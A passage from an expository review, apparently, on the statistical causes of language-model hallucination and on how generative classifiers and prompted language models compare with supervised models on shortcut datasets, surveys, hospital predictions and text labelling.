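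The argument can't apply to every model, because some models make no errors. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never outputs a falsehood, and neither does one that copies random documents from an error-free training set, but both fit the distribution of text badly. A model that matched the distribution exactly would also make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of training data. The open question is how many errors a model must make if it fits the distribution well but not perfectly.

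### Using a language model as a classifier

Kalai and colleagues divide a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They write |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. The training distribution, p, assigns probability only to valid texts. The model's error rate is the total probability that its own distribution, p̂, assigns to texts in E.

They then define a supervised task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier has to label texts as valid or as errors. Half of the examples are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task without further training. It labels a text "valid" if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of examples it labels wrongly, and the main theorem states that

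error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ is the difference between how often the model produces texts in T, p̂(T), and how often they occur in the training distribution, p(T).

Suppose each text states the birthday of one of 100 people, and people write about all 100 equally often. Ignoring leap years, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones (364 per person). The training text gives the birthdays of 80 people. A model gives each of those 80 true statements a probability of 1% and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 20 people. Each of these 7,300 statements has a probability of 0.0000274, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, or 0.0000275.

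As a classifier, this model rejects every false statement, but it also rejects the true statements about the 20 unfamiliar people. Those make up 20% of the valid half of the examples, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Texts above the threshold have a total probability of 80% under both the model and the training distribution, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 0.2 − 100/36,400, or 19.7%. The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

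The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the classifier's misclassification rate, but more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, which is at least twice as much. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. The model produces texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in real text, and the two frequencies differ by δ. Valid texts make up only a little of this output, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

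### Why training keeps the miscalibration small

A more cautious model could give the 20 unfamiliar people a total probability of 2% instead of 20%. Its error rate would fall from 19.9% to 2.0%, and δ would rise from 0 to 0.18. But its average cross-entropy would rise from 5.79 to 6.08, so training would favour the model that makes ten times as many errors. A model that gave the unfamiliar people zero probability would make no errors, but its cross-entropy would be infinite.

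Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply the model's probability for every text in T by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy as s changes is p̂(T) − p(T), and its size is δ. If δ is not zero, a slightly different s would lower the loss, so the model has not reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ after enough training.

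A small δ is a much weaker condition than a good fit. A model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero, although almost everything it produces is false.

### Facts that appear only once

The theorem is informative only if someone can work out how high the misclassification rate must be. Kalai and colleagues do this for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. In their setting, each prompt asks for one fact, and the correct answer is random and independent of the answers to other prompts. "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate is the number of prompts that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

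error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has.

Suppose the training data has 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only statement of that person's birthday, so the singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.5 percentage points, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 1.5 points. The model's error rate on birthdays is then at least 18.0%, minus δ. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be 11.8 points, and the lower bound would fall to 7.7%, minus δ.

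The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated algorithm that memorises the birthdays in its training data and picks random dates for everyone else. In the example with 100 million statements, its error rate would almost certainly not exceed 20.1%.

The singleton rate comes from a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of the training statements are singletons, a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the remaining data lacks. A new statement should therefore have about a 20% chance of giving a birthday that the training data lacks. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* cites a proof that this estimate is too high by at most 1/N on average.

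The rest of the proof uses the fact that training cannot depend on birthdays missing from the data, so one can imagine drawing those birthdays at random after training. In the Is-It-Valid task, the model will then be wrong half of the time on average about an unfamiliar person, whatever labels it gives to the 365 dates. The main theorem doubles that rate, which gives an error rate equal to the share of unseen facts.

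Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a similar bound for a setting without prompts or "I don't know" answers. One of its examples is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" because many people write such posts. But a model that uses the same probabilities to write whole posts will mostly produce false ones. If half of these posts state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the posts it generates.

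Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about systematic facts such as arithmetic. Language models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which fits this finding.

### Errors from a poor model

The main theorem also covers errors that have nothing to do with missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", with "her mind" and "his mind" as the possible endings. Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must give the endings the same probabilities in both cases. If it produces "her mind" 70% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time on the first prompt and 70% on the second. The average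 error rate is 50%, and it stays the same for any other split between the two endings, however much text the model is trained on.

Modern networks process much longer contexts but have other limitations. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models receive the word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

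Invented references are harder to explain. Lawyers have submitted court documents citing cases that a chatbot made up, and models often invent academic papers. But most real papers appear many times online, in places such as indexes and their authors' websites, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. That is plausible, but it means their bound for one-off facts does not explain one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

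### What generative and supervised learning share

Every example in the Is-It-Valid task has a correct label, so the task has a fixed target. Training a classifier on it would also include labelled errors, which pretraining on true text never provides. The classifier still could not tell which birthday is right for a person missing from its data, so the lack of a fixed target does not cause these errors. A supervised model that predicted birthdays from names would do just as badly on unfamiliar people.

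However, such a model's uncertainty would be easier to notice. It would give each date a probability of about 1/365, and its developer could set it to answer only when its highest probability exceeds a threshold. A language model's probabilities may be spread just as evenly, but sampling picks one date, and the user sees a sentence that looks the same as one about a well-known birthday.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that generative errors have the same statistical causes as supervised ones, such as too little data or a model that cannot represent the right answer. But the theorem holds in only one direction, since a low misclassification rate does not guarantee a low generative error rate. Suppose 30% of a model's output is one repeated false statement, and the rest is true statements in the right proportions. Used as a classifier, the model might mislabel only that statement out of 36,400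 false ones.

### How a system can escape the bound

The theorem holds for any language model, but it implies errors only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, so the theorem implies that its δ is large wherever the facts are unlearnable.

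A system can avoid errors without being overconfident, because δ measures the gap between the model's output and the training text, not the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. A system that states a birthday only when it is certain could be right every time and still have a large δ, because real text also gives the birthdays of obscure people. GPT-4's answers on a multiple-choice test were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards, but Kalai and Vempala point out that the test measured a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem.

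Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not by itself stop a base model from guessing. The model learns how often people write that phrase after a given prompt, which need not depend on whether the model has learned the answer. If the text gave dates for obscure people half the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time, a well-fitted model would still guess half the time. Abstaining whenever it lacks the answer would require a different objective, and tests that mark "I don't know" as wrong also discourage abstaining.

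A model with a large δ can still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study models that innovate, meaning that they give some probability to statements outside their training data. Like Kalai and Vempala, they assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under their bound, if at most one in a million unseen statements is true, then with 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements, so under these assumptions a model is certain to avoid hallucination only if it produces no new statements.

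### How realistic the assumptions are

Errors in real training text do not weaken the argument much. Kalai and colleagues assume perfect data to show that errors would occur even then, and they expect more with realistic data. They also assume that users' prompts follow the same distribution as training prompts. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails. Both expectations seem reasonable, although the theorem does not prove them.

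The assumption that facts follow no pattern matters more. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could produce true statements about lunches it never read about. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness with a number r, which limits how much more likely the most likely unseen fact can be than the average one. Their bound becomes weaker as r grows, and they accept that it would be of little use in a world where many people eat predictably. The same limit applies to Das and Srivastava's result, since a language model that correctly adds two numbers it has never seen together produces a statement that is both new and true.

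The 2025 and 2026 papers also assume that each fact has only one wording, which is realistic for a date in a fixed format but not for most facts. Kalai and colleagues think that several wordings would lead to more errors. Kalai and Vempala's earlier version avoids the assumption by adding up the probabilities of all the texts that state the same fact. Calibration is then very hard to measure, because a fact can have an enormous number of wordings.

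Outsiders can rarely calculate the bound for commercial chatbots, because companies seldom release their training data. The 20% figure for birthdays is illustrative and was not measured.

### Tests on small models

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on models small enough to allow complete control of the training data. It first used bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The data came from a film database, and each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model was trained on 10,000 of these facts, with some repeated more often than others, and the amount of repetition varied between models. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

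This is consistent with the bound, because miscalibration rose as well. But it doesn't clearly show that one-off facts caused all of the errors. With the number of examples fixed at 10,000, more repetition also means fewer different facts, so a bigram model has fewer films and directors to mix up. Part of the rise may therefore come from the model's weakness.

Miao and Kearns also tried making the models less calibrated. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases, even though the share of one-off facts stayed the same. The effect disappeared when they gave extra weight to all the examples, because this restored the original relative frequencies.

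They then fine-tuned four transformer models on invented biographies with seven attributes each, such as birth date, college and employer. For T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the hallucination rate by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a particular fact stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have kept slowly improving it. Cross-entropy training improved recall but left many false statements in the model's free-form output.

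The results were less encouraging for the two GPT-2 models, which generate text from left to right as most chatbots do. Extra repetition increased their hallucinations when it came near the end of training, reduced them by 8–10% when it came at the start, and had little or no effect when it came at both. This shows that greater miscalibration does not reliably reduce errors, which is consistent with the theorem because the theorem sets only a minimum. Miao and Kearns drew only qualitative conclusions because the numerical relationship varied so much between models and datasets. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. The paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala, so a more independent check would be useful.

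Das and Srivastava ran a similar test with models that predict each word from the previous one to six words. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews, then asked people and language models whether each new output could be a review. The share of outputs that were rejected closely followed the share that were new. This is weak evidence about chatbots, since such simple models often produce nonsense when they depart from their training text. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

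### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can also give a false answer when it has the information it needs. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that could fit either of two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers also asked the model about the relevant facts separately to check whether it knew them.

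Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models had error rates ranging from 2.50% to 37.23% across 2,925 questions. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered the separate questions correctly. The singleton rate cannot explain these errors, because they did not come from a missing fact.

A second set of 500 questions tested everyday choices. One question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The four models tested got between 3.6% and 36.4% of the questions wrong.

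Hu and colleagues propose that a common association, such as the one between special relativity and Einstein, can outweigh the detail that decides the question. They derive this from a mathematical model of how a language model answers, but the derivation assumes that once the prompt has named two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not change which one the model favours. This comes close to assuming the failure they want to explain, so their experiments are better evidence than their theorem.

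The advice to repeat facts in the training data may also have a drawback. Repetition makes a model less likely to have to guess Einstein's birthday, but if Hu and colleagues are right, it can also make "Einstein" a more likely wrong answer to questions about other physicists.

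## Which approach predicts better on the same task

Fitting a distribution causes some errors, but a generative model could still predict better than the alternatives. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some train a generative and a discriminative classifier on the same labelled data, which shows the effect of modelling the inputs. Others compare a prompted general-purpose language model with a supervised model built for the task. The second comparison is closer to the choice a hospital or a survey company faces, but the two models have learned from very different data.

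### Five datasets with misleading patterns

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak turned standard image and text generators into classifiers. For images, they trained a diffusion model to estimate the noise in a picture, given the picture's class. To classify a new picture, they added random noise to it and ran the network once for each class. They repeated this with 100 samples of noise and chose the class for which the network's estimates were most accurate. For text, they replaced the marker that opens each training text with one that names its class, then trained a language model as usual. To classify a new text, they tried each class marker and chose the one that made the text most probable.

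The researchers trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five datasets. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people are men. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, some of which mention particular groups of people. For these three, the table below reports "shifted" accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land. For Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue, shifted accuracy is measured on images from a hospital that supplied no training data. For FMoW, a set of satellite images, it is measured in the worst region at a later time.

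| Dataset | Standard, ordinary | Generative, ordinary | Standard, shifted | Best remedy, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

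"Standard" means a discriminative classifier trained in the usual way, and "best remedy" means the best of three methods that modify that training to counter shortcuts. The generative classifier had the highest shifted accuracy on every dataset, although it was tuned without knowledge of the shift. Its lead over the best remedy ranged from half a percentage point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds.

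On CivilComments, the generative classifier gained 8.1 points on the worst group but made more than twice as many errors on ordinary comments (20.2% compared with 9.4%). The best remedy, which gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight in training, gained 4.8 points on the worst group and lost only half a point on ordinary comments. Many people running a comment filter would probably prefer this remedy.

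### Architecture, noise and cost

The two kinds of classifier also differed in architecture, which could explain some of the gap. On CivilComments, the standard classifier was an encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once, while the generative one read from left to right. A discriminative classifier with the same left-to-right architecture had a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, compared with 53.3% for the encoder. That 17.6-point difference is larger than the generative classifier's 8.1-point lead over the encoder. But of the two left-to-right classifiers, the generative one was almost 26 points more accurate, which is good evidence that the training objective matters too.

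The image comparisons have no such matched test. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds, although even the largest was much smaller than the diffusion model. The diffusion model also worked on images compressed by a network that had been pretrained on other data. Replacing that network with a simple statistical method cut the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%, but raised the accuracy at Camelyon's new hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%. Pretraining may therefore account for part of the Waterbirds result, but 61.7% is still nearly double the standard classifier's score.

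The paper's simulation also shows that the better approach depends on the data. Each example had a reliable feature, a shortcut and 1,024 features of pure noise. When the reliable feature varied little within each class, the generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.

The researchers then varied the strength of the shortcut and the noise, using 32 training examples. With weak noise, logistic regression did better on both ordinary and shifted data. With strong noise, logistic regression used the noise to memorise the training examples, and the generative classifier did better on both. In a range between these, logistic regression did better on ordinary data by using the shortcut, and the generative classifier did better on shifted data. Waterbirds and FMoW resemble the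 strong-noise case, and CelebA and CivilComments resemble the intermediate one. These results are hard to use to predict which classifier will do better on a real dataset, because nobody knows how to measure the strength of the shortcut and the noise in one.

A generative classifier can be accurate without generating good images. On CelebA, the model reached 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, although the faces it generated had obvious flaws. To classify a picture correctly, it only has to assign the picture a higher probability under the right class than under the wrong one.

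The main practical drawback of generative classifiers is the amount of compute they need. A discriminative network classifies a picture in one pass, while the diffusion classifier needs 200 passes for a task with two classes and more than 6,000 for FMoW, which has 62. The text classifier needs only one pass per class, which is manageable for "toxic or not" but demanding for hundreds of categories. Li, Kumar and Pathak say these classifiers currently need an impractical amount of compute, especially diffusion models.

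### Unfamiliar pictures with high probability

A generative model can also estimate p(x), and researchers long expected this to help with unfamiliar inputs, because a system could decline to classify any picture that the model gives a low probability. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this method can fail badly.

A generative model called Glow, after training on CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles, gave far higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Using the model's probabilities to compress the pictures would take about 10,600 bits for a new CIFAR-10 picture but only 7,300 for a house number, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher probabilities to handwritten digits,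 and two other types of generative model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher probabilities to CIFAR-10 pictures.

Even a perfect model could behave this way. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture follows its own bell curve. The most probable single picture is then a uniform grey, with every number at its average. But the model would practically never generate that picture, because some numbers always land far from their averages. House-number pictures vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures and have similar average values, so they lie closer to the grey centre. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an explanation of this kind for a simplified version of Glow.

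Researchers still disagree about the cause. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises several explanations besides the one above. One is that the models' estimates contain errors, and another is that probabilities depend mostly on low-level details, which are similar across datasets, and very little on what a picture shows.

Better training may not solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which the model that fits the familiar data exactly is not the best at detecting unfamiliar data. In another test, detection steadily improved as the researchers deliberately made a model's fit worse. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the failure on house numbers and found that partly trained models mostly detected unfamiliar pictures better than fully trained ones.

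Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attribute the failures of likelihood-based detection to the use of raw pixels. They convert each picture into the internal features of a pretrained network, then fit a diffusion model to those features. The diffusion model's probabilities detect unfamiliar pictures about as well as the best other methods. This improvement depends on the pretrained network having already learned which features matter.

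Generative classifiers can give good results despite this failure because they compare the probabilities of the same picture under different classes. A smooth background might raise the probability under both "cat" and "dog" by the same factor, which would not change the answer. But the classifier will also label a house number as a cat or a dog, and a high p(x) does not show that the picture is either.

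### Text classifiers of different sizes

Ng and Jordan found that generative classifiers tend to do better than discriminative ones when there are few labelled examples, and worse when there are many. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues tested whether this still holds for transformers in *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025). They trained five kinds of text classifier from scratch on nine datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hate speech. The training sets ranged from 128 examples to all the available data, and the networks had one, six or twelve layers. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 runs.

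The old pattern held only for some network sizes. With one layer, every method performed close to chance on small training sets, and only the discriminative encoder improved with more examples. With six layers, a text diffusion model did best on small training sets, but the encoder overtook it on larger ones. With twelve layers, the diffusion model and a left-to-right generative classifier both beat the encoder on small training sets.

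With plentiful data, the best twelve-layer classifier combined generative and discriminative approaches. It learned to fill in hidden words in a text that ended with its label, then classified new texts by filling in the label. Kasa and colleagues suggest that predicting the other words helped the network find features that also work on new texts. Li, Kumar and Pathak got no benefit from adding word prediction to a left-to-right classifier, so the effect may depend on the architecture or the type of test.

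Kasa and colleagues also deleted random words or word parts from the test texts until each classifier's score fell by 10%. With twelve layers and all the training data, they had to delete 51% for the encoder, 54% for the diffusion model and only 38% for the left-to-right generative classifier. When they substituted random words instead, the figures were 32%, 36% and 29%. The left-to-right classifier is the type that avoided shortcuts on CivilComments, so a classifier that avoids shortcuts can still be more easily thrown off by garbled text than others.

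Kasa and colleagues looked most closely at a dataset with five levels of sentiment. On this dataset, the encoder's probabilities were well calibrated at every training set size, and the fill-in-the-word model matched it only when data was plentiful. Making the networks larger left calibration unchanged or made it worse, even when accuracy improved.

### Learning from bad data

Peng and Jin found that wrong labels hurt a diffusion model far more than a classifier, but their other experiments do not show a general weakness in generative models. When they trained GPT-2 on web text and replaced half of the tokens it had to predict with random ones, its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call a modest increase.

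A perfect fit to the corrupted data would produce nearly all of that increase. If half of the targets are random, an exact model gives the real next token about half its usual probability, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. The actual rise was 0.72, so the network seems to have learned almost as much about English as it would have from clean text. But sampling from its distribution would still produce a random token about half of the time, so "resilient" describes the loss better than the output. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid most of the damage, because the random half of the probability is spread across about 50,000 tokens.

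Classifiers also choose the most probable answer, and with enough data, random labelling errors may not reduce their accuracy. Peng and Jin trained a classifier on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. When they added an equal number of wrongly labelled examples, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%, a small gain they attribute to the extra training. On a subset with ten classes, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.8%.

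These experiments mostly used random errors, which are the easiest to average out. In a harder test, Peng and Jin trained translation and summarisation models partly on flawed outputs from an early version of the same model. When half of the targets were flawed, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarisation. They think summarisation was less affected because a long article gives more information about its summary than a sentence gives about its translation. If every training example contains the same mistake, neither a generative nor a discriminative model can detect the mistake from the data.

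### Predicting how people answer a survey

Most people who use a generative model for prediction describe the case in a prompt and ask for an answer, rather than training a model themselves. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, tested this approach with a 2024 survey of attitudes to AI in the 27 countries of the European Union. They gave four language models a profile of each respondent, with details such as age, job, education and trust in institutions, and asked the models to answer the survey as that person.

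They also trained four supervised models on the same information and the real answers. Each prediction came from a model trained on the other nine-tenths of the sample, about 9,800 or 11,300 people depending on the question. The table gives the average squared error for three scores, each on a scale from 1 to 4. "General" measures broad attitudes to AI, "effects" measures its perceived effects at work, and "use" measures attitudes to specific uses such as recruitment and monitoring.

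| Score | Always the average | Supervised models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1 mini | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.34 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Effects | 0.36 | 0.27–0.29 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Use | 0.43 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Every supervised model beat every language model on all three scores. The "always the average" column shows the error from giving every respondent the average score of the whole sample. It is not in the paper, but it follows from the errors, correlations and spreads that the researchers report. Claude was the only language model that clearly beat this rule, and only on two of the three scores.

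D'Ecclesiis and colleagues stress that the comparison is uneven, because the supervised models learned from thousands of real answers and the language models saw none. The language models did not even have the average score. Claude's answers on specific uses of AI were 0.255 points too negative on average. Correcting that alone would cut its error from 0.44 to 0.37, which is better than always predicting the average score but worse than every supervised model.

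Squared error also favours predictions close to the average. Suppose two models have both learned the exact distribution of answers among people with a given profile. One predicts the average answer, while the other samples an answer from the distribution, as a perfect generative model would. The second model's squared error will be twice as large on average. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because changing the temperature made little difference for the three language models the researchers tested this on.

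The supervised models' predictions varied only about half as much as the real answers, so an artificial sample built from them would contain too few people with strong opinions. On the first two scores, GPT-4.1 mini's answers varied about 80–85% as much as the real ones, and on several measures their overall distribution was closer to the real one. A researcher trying out a questionnaire might therefore prefer GPT-4.1 mini, even though it predicts individuals' answers less accurately.

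### Predictions about hospital patients

Clinical studies usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had the outcome than for a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard supervised method for tables of data. The trees scored 0.847 and GPT-4 scored 0.629 at predicting whether a patient would leave hospital within 24 hours. At predicting transfer to intensive care, the trees scored 0.894 and GPT-4 scored 0.602. Adding up to five similar patients with known outcomes to the prompt raised GPT-4's scores by only about 0.01.

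Those language models are old, and the hospital discharge test gave the tree models an advantage. Many of its inputs came from logs of how staff used the electronic records, and the researchers had kept the 15 log features that were most useful to a tree model. Later comparisons still mostly favoured supervised models. *REACT-LLM* (2025) tested 15 language models on seven clinical tasks, and none beat the traditional methods, with one exception on a single measure. In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 0.589 when prompted to predict which patients would develop epilepsy after a head injury.

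The better approach can also differ between hospitals. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that predicts which emergency patients will return and be admitted within nine days of going home. A language model summarises how ill the patient was, then predicts the outcome from that summary and other records. At Weill Cornell in New York, the system scored 0.703 without examples and 0.746 with three examples of each outcome in the prompt, while the best supervised model scored 0.723. At Vanderbilt in Tennessee, the best version of the system scored 0.789, and logistic regression on the structured records alone scored 0.799.

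The Vanderbilt sample contained only 106 returning patients, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured records already captured most of the useful information, leaving little for a language model to add by reading the notes. The language model also had drawbacks that AUROC does not measure. At Weill Cornell, it used about 17,600 tokens per patient and took about 1.4 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for a traditional model. About 24% of its summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the records did not support.

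### How many labelled examples a supervised model needs

Supervised models improve with more labels, so the value of a prompt can be stated as a number of labelled examples. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) describes how to find this number by training a supervised model on larger and larger samples until it overtakes the prompted one.

*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model with two supervised methods at predicting hospital outcomes. The model, also called MedJev, has nine billion parameters and outputs a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The supervised methods were trained on between 25 and 1,000 labelled cases. The table shows MedJev's AUROC, the better supervised AUROC, and roughly how many labelled cases were needed before either supervised method matched MedJev.

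| Outcome | MedJev | Best supervised | Labels needed to match MedJev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission, predicted two hours after arrival | 0.742 | 0.824 | 100 |
| Admission, predicted at first assessment | 0.745 | 0.809 | 200 |
| Stay longer than seven days | 0.688 | 0.734 | 200 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.671 | 0.684 | 1,000 |
| Death in hospital | 0.926 | 0.902 | More than 1,000 |

Deaths are rare, so 1,000 labelled admissions would include only about 22. The full training data had over 265,000 admissions, and a supervised model trained on all of them might well have caught up. The difference of 0.024 between MedJev and the better supervised model could also have been due to chance. Lee and colleagues had adapted MedJev using notes from the same hospital's database, which complicates the comparison, although the general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.899 for predicting deaths,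 almost as high as the supervised model.

Lee and colleagues suggest that death depends mainly on how ill a patient is, while admission and length of stay also depend on a hospital's policies and free beds. A language model could learn about severe illness from general medical text, but it would need local data to learn when a particular hospital admits patients. This is plausible but does not explain GPT-5.2's poor result on epilepsy, which does not depend on hospital policy.

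A good ranking can also come with very inaccurate probabilities. MedJev gave patients an average risk of death of 31%, when only 2.6% of them died. Lee and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which applies the formula

new log odds = a × old log odds + b

and chooses a and b to fit a set of labelled cases. With 50 labelled patients, the typical gap between predicted and actual risk fell from 29 percentage points to about 3. Part of that improvement must come simply from learning that few patients die. If a is positive, the formula never changes which of two patients has the higher predicted risk, so it can't improve the AUROC.

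On other tabular data, a prompt may replace fewer labels. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) tested five language models on 32 datasets. With no labelled examples, the medium and large models did about as well as TabPFN-3 Plus, a model designed to learn from small tables, did with 16. Collecting 16 labels is easy for most tasks, but it could take years for a rare disease.

### Labelling text

Results are also mixed on text, where language models might be expected to do better than on hospital tables. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), three models trained to label reports of political violence were right on 73–80% of a sample of 2,000, compared with 66% for the best prompted commercial model. The most accurate model in the study had only 110 million parameters. The prompts were simple, and according to the paper, examples or step-by-step reasoning would probably have helped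 the commercial models.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that the better approach depends on the kind of label. Most prompted language models matched or beat a trained model at judging whether a text was positive or negative, but most did worse at identifying its genre or topic. Genre and topic labels follow guidelines written for the particular dataset, which define, for example, what counts as an opinion piece. This resembles the difference between predicting deaths and predicting admissions, since a prompted model does worse when the right answer depends on local rules. A prompt could include those rules, but examples may convey them better when they are hard to put into words.

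Examples in a prompt don't always help. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) asked models how sentences portray people's trustworthiness, sociability and competence. The language models consistently did worse with examples than without. A small trained model sometimes did better than GPT-5.2 on these subjective labels.

In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), all five prompted language models scored higher than all 14 trained models at deciding which kind of doctor a patient should see. The weakest language model scored 88.3%, about two points above the best trained transformer, but that difference was not statistically significant.

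Many of the supervised models in these comparisons also relied on training without labels. The 110-million-parameter model that did best on political violence was first trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. In the epilepsy study, classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of the records did much better than language models that answered a prompt. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes a one-billion-parameter language model that beat far larger general-purpose models on five hospital tasks after it was trained on labelled cases. Its probabilities were also well calibrated.

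A generative model can also do well without labels for the task if it learned from suitable data. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) describes a model trained to predict what comes next in patients' medical records. Without further training, the model predicted readmission for heart failure and the need for heart bypass surgery better than supervised models based on counts of medical events. It matched the best of them at predicting heart failure in people with diabetes.

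## Whether reliability can be measured without a fixed target

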